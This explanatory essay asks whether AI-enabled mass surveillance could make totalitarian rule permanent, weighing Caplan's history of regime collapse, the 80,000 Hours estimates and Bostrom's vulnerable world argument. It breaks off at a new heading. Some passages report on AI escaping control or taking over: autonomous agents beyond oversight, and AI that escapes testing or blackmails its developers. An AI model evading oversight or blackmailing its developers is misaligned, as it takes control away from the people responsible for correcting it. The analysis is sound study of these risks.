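# AI-enabled mass surveillance as a catastrophic and lock-in risk

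## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

AI mass surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to monitor a whole population, or large groups within it, without suspecting any particular person of wrongdoing. Most people who want governments to ban it argue that it already invades privacy and helps governments punish their critics. Some writers also think a ban belongs alongside bans on AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, because the worst result of such surveillance, a totalitarian state, may be irreversible.

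Parts of this argument have been made publicly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that an AI-enabled takeover of democracy, with mass domestic surveillance as one of its forms, is "no less catastrophic than bioweapons". He wants AI companies to track the danger the way they track biological and cyber risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treats domestic mass surveillance as a red line, meaning a use of AI that the law should forbid without weighing individual cases. He also wants an international taboo, because he thinks some uses of AI amount to an attempt to "permanently steal" people's freedom. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, lists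 mass surveillance alongside nuclear launch decisions and weapons of mass destruction.

A comparison with bioweapons isn't yet an argument, though, and neither is a place on a list. Written out, the argument needs four steps.

1. Cost: AI makes watching people cheap.
2. Resistance: a government that watches everyone can prevent resistance.
3. Permanence: the regime then lasts.
4. Prevention: a ban would lower the risk.

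The conclusion depends on all four claims. Someone could agree that AI lets a dictator crush every protest but still expect the regime to fall in a war. Another person could find it quite plausible that such a regime would be permanent, but think a ban would bind only the governments that were never going to build the system.

### What could count as evidence

Cost is the easiest of the four to test. Barak points out that authoritarian regimes have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on people. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. If software can do that work, researchers can measure the saving by scoring an AI model on surveillance tasks, or by counting staff and budgets where police have bought a system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares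 six AI systems in countries from the United States to China, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance, but it takes this from earlier literature rather than measuring it. The claim is made confidently, but few studies test it directly. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that surveillance has had less empirical study than other harms from language models.

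Resistance is harder to study, partly because surveillance could prevent it in two different ways. The police might find organisers before they organise anything, as Amodei imagines when he describes a government detecting pockets of disloyalty and stamping them out. Or people might silence themselves because they think someone is watching. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, emphasise this chilling effect, which they expect to suffocate the foundations of democratic society. Researchers can use formal models to work out when either effect would be strong enough to stop a revolt, and can compare heavily and lightly watched places to see whether protests become rarer. But a quiet population may be frightened, content or waiting for a better moment, and these look much the same from outside. Some researchers are also sceptical about both cost and resistance.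 Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, dispute the common picture of AI as a silver bullet for autocrats and argue that it has inherent weaknesses.

Nobody can observe a regime lasting a thousand years, so the evidence on permanence has to be indirect. Historians can study how earlier regimes ended and whether better surveillance would have removed the cause. The rest of the evidence is theoretical. Most published arguments for permanence treat surveillance as one of several means of keeping power, alongside autonomous weapons and AI systems that outlive the dictator.

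Judging whether prevention would work takes legal texts, the record of enforcement, and some judgement about who would obey. Schneier and Penney claim only that bans on facial recognition and similar technology can slow development. Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to AI totalitarianism, and he relies on withholding chips to counter that danger. US laws don't bind Beijing, so a finding that a ban works in one country is weak evidence that it lowers the risk where the risk is greatest. A ban could also do harm if the forbidden monitoring would have caught someone building a biological weapon.

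### Mass surveillance and the work AI does in it

Targeted surveillance starts with a suspicion. The police name a person or a place, give a judge their reasons, and get a warrant to watch within limits. In mass surveillance, the state watches everybody first and then uses the data to find suspects.

The boundary between mass and targeted surveillance is not always obvious. A network of licence-plate cameras conducts mass surveillance even if an officer later looks up only one car, because it records every passing car, including those of people whom nobody suspects. A government also conducts mass surveillance when it buys records about millions of people from a commercial seller, a practice Barak describes as a way of laundering surveillance. Monitoring one ethnic group, as China does with the Uyghurs, is mass surveillance too.

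Employees of OpenAI and Google who filed a court brief in support of Anthropic use the term more narrowly. In the brief, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, they define AI-enabled mass surveillance as the ability to monitor and act on the behaviour of an entire population, continuously and in real time. They add that the devices already exist, with about 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States as of 2018. But cameras and data streams are only inputs to that ability. A study of licence-plate readers is therefore direct evidence about mass surveillance in the wide sense, but only indirect evidence about it in the brief's narrower sense.

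AI takes over three tasks that used to need people. One is identifying individuals, which includes matching a face to a name or an anonymous account to its owner. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) sketches a case in which a protester connects a TikTok account to a shop once, for a discount, and that is enough for federal agencies that have legally bought the shop's data to know who is posting.

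Another task is reading what people say and ranking it. Ball, who reported on the files Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked for success stories, the NSA could point only to a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terror group. Amodei's example is a government that records every conversation on every street corner, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. This used to be pointless because nobody could sort through the recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. It might produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.

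The remaining task is to link the records of each person's purchases, messages, contacts and movements in one file. In Ball's hypothetical scenario, the police have linked these records before a protest begins, and their cameras raise an alert when certain people cross a police line. Ball claims that every component of this system already exists and is in widespread use. That bears on what the system would cost, but doesn't show that the whole would work as described.

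Cheap AI surveillance also needs few people to run it. Barak worries about this separately from the cost, because AI agents won't leak documents or refuse an illegal order, as human officials sometimes do.

### Totalitarianism, lock-in and the size of a disaster

An autocracy is a government in which power is highly concentrated. Totalitarianism is the kind of autocracy that demands the enforced subservience of the whole population, in private life as well as public. The difference matters because autocracies are common and most of them don't try to control what people say in private. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the research institute V-Dem as classing about half the world's countries as autocratic. Sania and colleagues use a looser concept, treating authoritarianism as a set of practices that democracies can adopt too.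 Their cases can therefore show a democracy adopting an authoritarian practice, which is bad but far short of totalitarianism.

Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. No regime has come close. Lock-in is the more general term for a situation in which people can no longer change a set of institutions or values, or are very unlikely to. It can happen at any scale and need not involve tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could let a group lock in its own views.

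A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm across many countries, from which recovery may still be possible. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could have been. A totalitarian regime could meet the second part of this definition without killing many people, if it covered enough of the world and never ended.

Common measures of catastrophe can miss a lasting tyranny. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A tyranny that killed few people and kept the economy growing might reach neither threshold, however long it lasted. The Khmer Rouge, by contrast, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years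 of rule. That exceeds a million deaths, but it happened in one country, so it isn't a catastrophe if the term means harm across many countries. These labels classify disasters by how far they reach and whether anyone recovers, not by how wicked they are.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say AI surveillance could make tyranny permanent may mean any of three things, which need very different evidence.

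The national version of the claim is that AI surveillance could keep one country oppressed for generations, which would be terrible. This requires cheap surveillance, a population that can't organise, and a regime that stays lucky for a few decades, but it doesn't require the oppression to last forever.

In the great-power version, one of the world's largest states could become totalitarian and stay that way, with nobody inside or outside able to change it. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario of this kind, which it calls "one country is lost". The government doesn't have to invent the technology, because it can buy, copy or steal it. Humanity wouldn't lose its whole future, but a substantial fraction of people would live under indefinite oppression. 80,000 Hours suggests that the capture of a powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Whether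 to call this existential depends on how much of the future the country controls.

The global version of the claim is that the whole world could end up locked in. According to 80,000 Hours, for totalitarianism to ruin humanity's future, a regime would have to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Surveillance helps least with domination. Amodei gets to a global dictatorship only by combining two concerns: repression at home that nobody can overthrow, and an AI advantage that lets one country overpower the others. He also describes a world of several rival autocracies, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own people. Such a world might have no free country and no single ruler, but each regime would still have enemies capable of destroying it.

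If someone proved that AI cameras had ended all protest in one country for thirty years, that would be excellent evidence for the national version, but we would still have no evidence about how the regime would fare in a war, what the dictator's successor would do, or how the government would come to rule places where it has no cameras. Pressure from other states is one of the main ways totalitarian regimes have been defeated, and a government's surveillance of its own citizens does not weaken other states.

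Bryan Caplan, an economist whose estimates 80,000 Hours quotes, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Caplan admits that these are guesses. Still, the two conditional figures differ by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries, which no study of cameras in a single country could determine.

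Doubts about the global version don't carry over to the national one, either, so someone who thinks a thousand-year world dictatorship is a fantasy may still have ample reason to want a ban. But the comparison with weapons of mass destruction was supposed to rest on irreversibility. If one country is oppressed for generations and then recovers, its oppression was not irreversible in the sense that the great-power and global versions require.

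### The rights camp and the safety camp

The rights camp is made up of people who oppose AI surveillance mainly because it wrongs people now, through privacy violations, discrimination and repression. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is representative. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risk to human rights, and names biometric mass surveillance as one of them. It says that systems enabling mass surveillance "are no longer hypothetical risks" and that human-rights law already requires such limits, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on a forecast. Another recurring reason in this camp, given by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024), is that the harm falls disproportionately on already marginalised groups.

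The safety camp consists of people who work on AI mainly to prevent catastrophe or the permanent loss of human control. They usually mean losing control to machines. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a post expressing this concern by Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mass surveillance does not quite fit this concern, because in a surveillance state some humans remain firmly in control while everyone else has permanently lost it.

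Many people belong to both camps. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio fears AI systems that nobody can control and gives the protection of democracy and human rights as a reason to act. Barak compares surveillance to bioweapons but draws his reasons from the Fourth Amendment and the Snowden revelations. In *HRC63* (2026), an opening statement to the Human Rights Council, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, shared the concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and asked countries to agree on red lines. His examples were AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails its developers. Later in the speech he described digital surveillance as a tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not connect it to existential risk.

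## The argument that surveillance could make totalitarian rule permanent

Writers who do connect surveillance to existential risk tend to go back to Caplan, the economist whose estimates appeared above. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived because such regimes always are, or because they were unlucky. If they always are, he thought, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If it was bad luck, future dictators can learn from past mistakes, and few risks are more urgent to head off early. Caplan mostly favored the bad luck explanation. But he also thought better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, which is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of a ban.

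### Why totalitarian regimes ended, according to Caplan

In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan gives popular revolt almost no part in explaining how totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had picked fewer fights. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. They held power very securely while they were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that Stalin's and Mao's systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, rather than because people were miserable.

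The weak point of totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China was succession. After Stalin died, Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed him, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the Party's "mistakes", but as they grew old, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power soon after Mao's death and privatised farming in all but name. Caplan thinks both parties could have made such reforms much less likely. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have killed every official he suspected of capitalist sympathies, including Deng.

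Caplan argues that people who had spent their lives climbing a totalitarian party stopped believing in it because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials could see this best. A regime can shut its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow other countries' ideas, and eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan described this as a dilemma in a post on Econlib (2005), because a totalitarian state has to shield its future leaders from outside influences to last, but expose them to those influences to keep up with its rivals.

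The dilemma disappears if there is no freer world to envy or fall behind. Caplan's main political fear is therefore a world government that turns totalitarian, since it could stagnate indefinitely without a rival overtaking it. A handful of totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the historical regimes, because all would be equally miserable. But each additional independent country raises the chance that one of them liberalises and makes the rest look bad.

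All this rests on very few cases, as Caplan admits. He counts the collapse of the entire Soviet bloc as basically one data point. It is also hard to infer much from the absence of revolt under Stalin and Mao, because both ran enormous systems of informers and terror, and perhaps nobody revolted because the surveillance worked. That wouldn't refute Caplan, who argues that secret police with paper files were already good enough, but it does mean we can't learn from his history how little surveillance a regime needs.

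### What a telescreen could not do

Caplan worries about any technology that would solve the problem of succession. The simplest is life extension. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if it had been good enough to keep them in peak condition. Genetic tests could keep independent-minded people out of the party, brain scans could expose officials who only pretend to believe, and psychiatric drugs could make everyone more docile.

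He writes that technology like the telescreen, the two-way television through which the police in Orwell's novel watch people at home, would make it easier to root out dissent but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". The Soviet Union after Stalin showed that a government can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who ended the system were closet sceptics inside the party, and telescreens would have done little to expose them.

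The chapter on nanotechnology in the same book gives a stronger warning. It argues that a state that knew its people's every movement would have more power than the most repressive regimes in history, and that misuse of this power on a global scale could be a catastrophic risk. Both chapters may be right, because a government can have extreme power over its citizens and still lose a war or choose the wrong successor.

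AI may weaken Caplan's argument, though. A telescreen shows the police what someone is doing, while the software Amodei imagines would also analyse a person's conversations to estimate what they believe, which is close to what Caplan expected of brain scans. If it worked on ministers and generals, surveillance would help with succession after all. Nobody has shown that it would, and party officials' beliefs may be especially hard to detect because they have had whole careers to practise hiding their doubts.

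Screening also depends on the priorities of the people who do it. On Caplan's account, the Politburo let a reformer become leader because its members hadn't made holding power their top priority, and better information would not have changed their priorities. Screening also doesn't restrain a leader who already controls the system. Khrushchev, for example, had already reached the top when he denounced Stalin's tyranny.

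### Caplan's estimates

Caplan puts the probability of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he estimates 3% when parents remain free to use it as they like and 10% when governments regulate it extensively. He gives no figure for surveillance.

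The figures for countries also put a limit on how likely Caplan can think world government is. Let *p* be the probability that the number of countries falls to one, and suppose that every other future carries only the 0.1% risk. Then

25% × *p* + 0.1% × (1 − *p*) = 5%,

which gives a *p* of about 20%. If worlds with only a few countries left are riskier than 0.1%, as he presumably believes, *p* has to be lower. On these numbers, anyone who wants to prevent permanent totalitarianism should care a great deal about keeping countries independent.

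Caplan offers the numbers to make disagreements explicit, and he doesn't seem frightened by them. In another Econlib post, written after he finished the book, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. This is consistent with his 5% estimate, because a danger spread over a thousand years can be large for humanity while posing little risk to anyone now alive.

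One of Caplan's reasons for optimism has become more contentious since 2008. Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the others. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so. He expected world government to come about democratically or not at all. If he is wrong, the number of countries could fall to one much faster than he imagined.

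### Robust totalitarianism and unrecoverable dystopia

Later writers gave AI a larger role in the argument. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. In a passage from his research agenda that 80,000 Hours quotes, he says that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints could enable it. Mass surveillance relies on sensors and digital footprints, so it is one of several factors in his account. He also worries that in democracies, control could shift from the public to elites, and especially to leaders.

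In *The Precipice* (2020), which 80,000 Hours cites, the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. One kind of unrecoverable dystopia is an enforced dystopia, in which a small group imposes a terrible world on everyone else. Totalitarian rule would fit this description well, but only if humanity never recovered from it.

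### How AI might remove the causes of collapse

80,000 Hours gives resistance a larger historical role than Caplan does. According to its profile, past totalitarian regimes fell because of some combination of external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem, and AI could help a dictator deal with each of them.

External competition mostly means war, which ended the regimes of the Nazis, Mussolini, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or get what it wanted by threatening to. 80,000 Hours compares this with the Gulf War, in which the United States had an overwhelming advantage in computing and precision-guided weapons. But Iraq was a far weaker country to begin with, and one battlefield victory falls far short of ruling the world. Caplan's doubt about how long anyone could keep such a lead applies here too.

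Surveillance protects a regime mainly against internal resistance. If the police can read everyone's messages and see who meets whom, they can break up a movement while it still consists of a few people talking. Sania and colleagues describe how surveillance systems feed predictive policing, in which software forecasts who will cause trouble, and they call the result anticipatory repression. Military leaders have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. But technology can also help the opposition. 80,000 Hours notes that it can make information easier to share, and Caplan mentions critics of Orwell who point to the fax machines and photocopiers that helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

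Rulers have long tried to avoid the problem of succession by extending their own lives. 80,000 Hours cites examples from *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Several Chinese emperors experimented with elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions in state money on life extension, an effort that reportedly produced a yoghurt drink. AI might speed up medical research, but 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

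Surveillance contributes less to the other two tasks. A regime that already dominated the world could monitor everybody else's technological progress and attack anyone who seemed to be catching up. But this would be surveillance of laboratories and armies, and it would help to preserve the regime's dominance only after the regime had achieved it. With succession, surveillance could help to expose disloyal candidates, subject to the difficulties above, but it can't keep the old leader alive or make the new one want the same things.

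How much surveillance would help totalitarian regimes last therefore depends partly on whether Caplan's history is right. If it is, surveillance mainly strengthens them against internal resistance, which they were already handling. If 80,000 Hours is right that internal resistance was an important cause of collapse, surveillance could do more to keep them in power.

### How institutions could last for millions of years

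Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the fullest attempt to show that a dictator could leave his country to a machine. They assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They conclude that an institution made of such systems could probably pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would set up such an institution.

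An institution of this kind would have to preserve a record of what its founders wanted. Written constitutions do this badly, because their authors can't foresee every situation and later generations can't ask them what they meant. An AGI could spend years learning exactly how the founders would judge hard cases. The institution could then store the AGI as a file and run it whenever somebody needed a ruling. It might also be possible to store a working copy of a founder's brain.

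Files decay, but computer scientists know how to correct the errors. Suppose the institution stores several copies of a piece of data, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next inspection. At each inspection, the institution accepts the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 inspections, and with five copies about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, while the storage needed rises only in proportion to their number. The same method works for calculations, with somewhat more overhead. It assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fire could destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would have to spread them around the planet.

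It is easier for an institution to remember its goal than to stay committed to it. To act competently, an AI system has to learn about the world, and learning may change its values, as it often does with people. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to prevent this. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, so that its values had no time to drift. It could have systems with little experience supervise those with more, or give the same problem to many copies and take a vote. It could keep its AI systems from encountering any philosophical argument that reliably changed their minds. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

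The institution would also have to defend itself. Here the authors assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Strikes could no longer bring it down, because AI systems would do all the essential work, and no army could match it. Coups would be impossible if the soldiers and officials were all loyal machines.

The authors are fairly confident about storage and defence. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals indefinitely, although they know of no convincing objection. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts stagnation. They put the probability that a society lasting trillions of years is feasible at 20% or more.

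These are large assumptions. Somebody must already have solved the problem of making AGI do what its owners want, and one institution must have defeated or absorbed every rival. If both are true, that institution can probably keep its position, but the assumptions have already removed most of what made past tyrannies fragile.

The authors also cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg that fits poorly with Caplan's emphasis on succession. It suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. The two views don't flatly contradict each other, because Caplan was writing about totalitarian leaders, and Stalin and Mao did die in office. But if old age explains so little about why dictators in general lose power, an immortal dictator without a loyal machine army may not last very long.

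### Loyalty, promises and world government

MacAskill returned to lock-in with Fin Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is about a period when AI makes technology advance extremely fast. They say rather little about how the surveillance and lie detection they list would make a regime permanent. Their argument relies more on AI having permanent values. No human regime can be certain that its supporters will stay loyal, but it would be much easier to be certain of AI supporters.

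They also think advanced AI could let people make promises they can't later break. A state might irrevocably commit to retaliating against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating also hurt its own people. A group of democracies could also promise to resist any state that tried to dominate the others, and the would-be dominator would have to believe them. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the similar point that people might use stability in general to protect basic human rights or liberal democracy.

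MacAskill and Moorhouse share Caplan's concern about world government, but think it could come sooner. Caplan expected countries to merge over centuries, as the members of the European Union have begun to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that explosive economic and industrial growth could make a global government more likely. Its constitution might last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no other states to compete with and would have AI to keep it in place. Such a government could be good, but there is a danger that people might write its constitution in a hurry, or that whoever was ahead at the time might write it alone.

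### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours multiplies three probabilities to get a rough figure for the next century. It gives a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible. It gives a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use them for this purpose, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. So

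0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125,

or about 0.3%, a little more than one chance in 330.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the previous ones. The 25% for trying must therefore be the chance that somebody tries once the technology exists, and it could easily be higher. Many rulers have wanted to stay in power forever, so a 25% chance that nobody tries seems more plausible than a 75% chance. Raising the probability of trying to 75% would triple the total to roughly 0.9%.

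80,000 Hours seems least sure of the chance of success, and says it could be much higher or lower than 5%. If it is 20%, the total becomes 1.25%, or one in 80, and if it is 1%, the total is one in 1,600. The 5% also depends partly on 80,000 Hours' expectation that the rest of the world will resist, so it would become less accurate if readers felt reassured by it and did nothing.

If the risk stayed at 0.3% in each of the next ten centuries, the total over a thousand years would be about 3%, not far from Caplan's 5%. This is weaker support than it looks, because Caplan is estimating the chance of a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours includes scenarios in which a regime entrenches itself in one large country. 80,000 Hours also cites Caplan's estimate, so the two guesses aren't independent.

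Neither figure isolates surveillance. The 80,000 Hours calculation covers entrenchment with AI in general, including autonomous armies, cyberweapons and machine successors. Surveillance's share is the difference between that risk and the risk if dictators had all of those but couldn't use AI to watch people. If the chance of success would then be 4% instead of 5%, the total would fall from 0.31% to 0.25%, so AI surveillance would add about a 1 in 1,600 chance of permanent tyranny. If the chance of success would be 1%, surveillance would add a 1 in 400 chance. If surveillance makes no difference to success, as Caplan's argument suggests, its share is zero. None of these writers estimates this share, and I don't see how one could get a reliable estimate from their arguments.

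Removing even a 1 in 1,600 chance that billions of people would be oppressed for thousands of years would be worth some effort. But a ban would reduce the risk by that much only if everyone whose compliance mattered obeyed it.

### How much of the argument depends on surveillance

Mass surveillance isn't sufficient for permanence on anybody's account, since it neither wins wars nor keeps an ageing dictator alive.

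*AGI and Lock-in* considers giving every person an AI watcher of human ability and concludes that the cost wouldn't be an insurmountable obstacle. At 2022 prices it would have been, so the conclusion depends on computing getting cheaper. The authors estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy, and the world had enough chips for only a few million such systems. The authors report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade. After one such decade, the annual bill would be between $2 trillion, the size of a large military budget, and $120 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy.

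But the authors doubt that a dominant institution would need anything so thorough. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power of similar strength, or settling space beyond its reach. It would have little reason to care about people's opinions, because people could not harm it. If weapons of mass destruction became easy to make, it might have to watch everyone closely to stop people from making them, but the authors point out that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have the same problem.

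The argument that totalitarian rule could become permanent is strongest when the ruler has a loyal machine army, but mass surveillance of political opinion matters least to such a ruler because he can let people complain. Surveillance matters much more to a ruler who depends on human soldiers, police officers and officials, because they can desert him and protesters can win them over. But that ruler also has a human successor and foreign enemies, so the argument that his regime will last forever is weaker.

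One reply is that a regime could become permanent in stages, and this is probably the best reason to take surveillance seriously as a lock-in risk. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an already dominant actor that first makes itself secure for a few decades, then uses the time to improve its technology and extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and then further. A weaker regime could try something similar. Ordinary AI surveillance might keep a dictator in power through a crisis that would otherwise have removed him, so that he is still there when somebody builds an AI system that can replace his army. In this scenario, surveillance determines who is in power when permanent rule becomes possible, but doesn't itself make that rule permanent.

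How much this worries you should depend on how soon you expect AGI. If it is five years away, surveillance only has to protect a regime for five years, which is a modest requirement. If it is a century away, surveillance has to protect the regime from every coup, war and liberal-minded successor in the meantime, and nothing in Caplan's history suggests that it could. AGI timing matters in this way for the claims about permanent rule, but not for the claim that one country could be oppressed for a few generations.

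### Would autonomous AI make dictators less secure?

The argument so far is about AI that a dictator owns and controls. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, denies that states will be able to control AI. He thinks the main danger is that autonomous AI takes power away from governments of every kind, and that the usual fear about AI in the hands of bad governments misses this.

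Veitch argues that law works by telling people what they ought to do and punishing them if they don't, but an autonomous AI system isn't a legal person, and the threat of punishment neither motivates nor deters it. He compares applying law to such a system with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Governments adopt AI for surveillance, identification and other basic functions because it promises to be efficient, and it becomes increasingly hard to withdraw. He gives the example of AI agents that run on blockchains, where they can hold money and operate without any government's oversight. He thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable, and expects even the most autocratic government to have no more success with autonomous AI than with stopping the wind from carrying pollution over its borders.

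If Veitch is right, a dictator who automates his secret police depends on something he can't command. Human informers might betray him, but he understands them and knows how to frighten them.

But the argument about law doesn't establish this by itself. Dictators don't rely on the law to control their tools. A ruler who distrusts a surveillance system can switch it off, retrain it or destroy the data centre, whether or not the system can understand the law. For Veitch's conclusion to follow, AI would have to be beyond physical and technical control as well as legal control, and he offers much less evidence for that.

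*AGI and Lock-in* addresses this objection more fully, though it wasn't written in response to Veitch. It accepts that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its owners want, but argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. The institution could make do with AI of roughly human ability whose values were only similar to its own. It could also use slow and wasteful methods, such as testing each system in thousands of simulated crises or examining its internal computations in detail, because no competitor would be forcing it to hurry.

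Only a regime that has already won has that last advantage. A dictator who is still competing with other countries can't accept AI that is much slower or weaker than theirs, so he has to deploy systems that he has had less time to test and understands less well. Veitch's objection is therefore strongest during the struggle for dominance, which is also the stage that 80,000 Hours considers difficult. The objection is a reason to lower the 5%.

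Uncontrollable AI would make permanent human tyranny less likely, but it would create another way for people to lose their freedom permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if rulers keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. The dictator would then lose power without his subjects regaining it.

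## The argument that surveillance protects against catastrophe

Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to want more surveillance. If one person could kill a billion others with equipment from an ordinary kitchen, governments might have to watch every kitchen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It is awkward for people who want to ban mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk, because it starts from the same concern and reaches almost the opposite conclusion.

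### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, Szilard couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments,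 the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. In the more optimistic version, governments respond to the destruction of several cities by confiscating glass and batteries, and they enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

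He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but humanity might still recover.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such a disaster is extremely unlikely even if governance stays as it is. He also shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it, using the example of a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire is unknown there until somebody learns enough chemistry to start one, and it then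 burns everything it reaches. Similarly, our survival so far is little evidence about the dangers of inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Which dangers surveillance would help with

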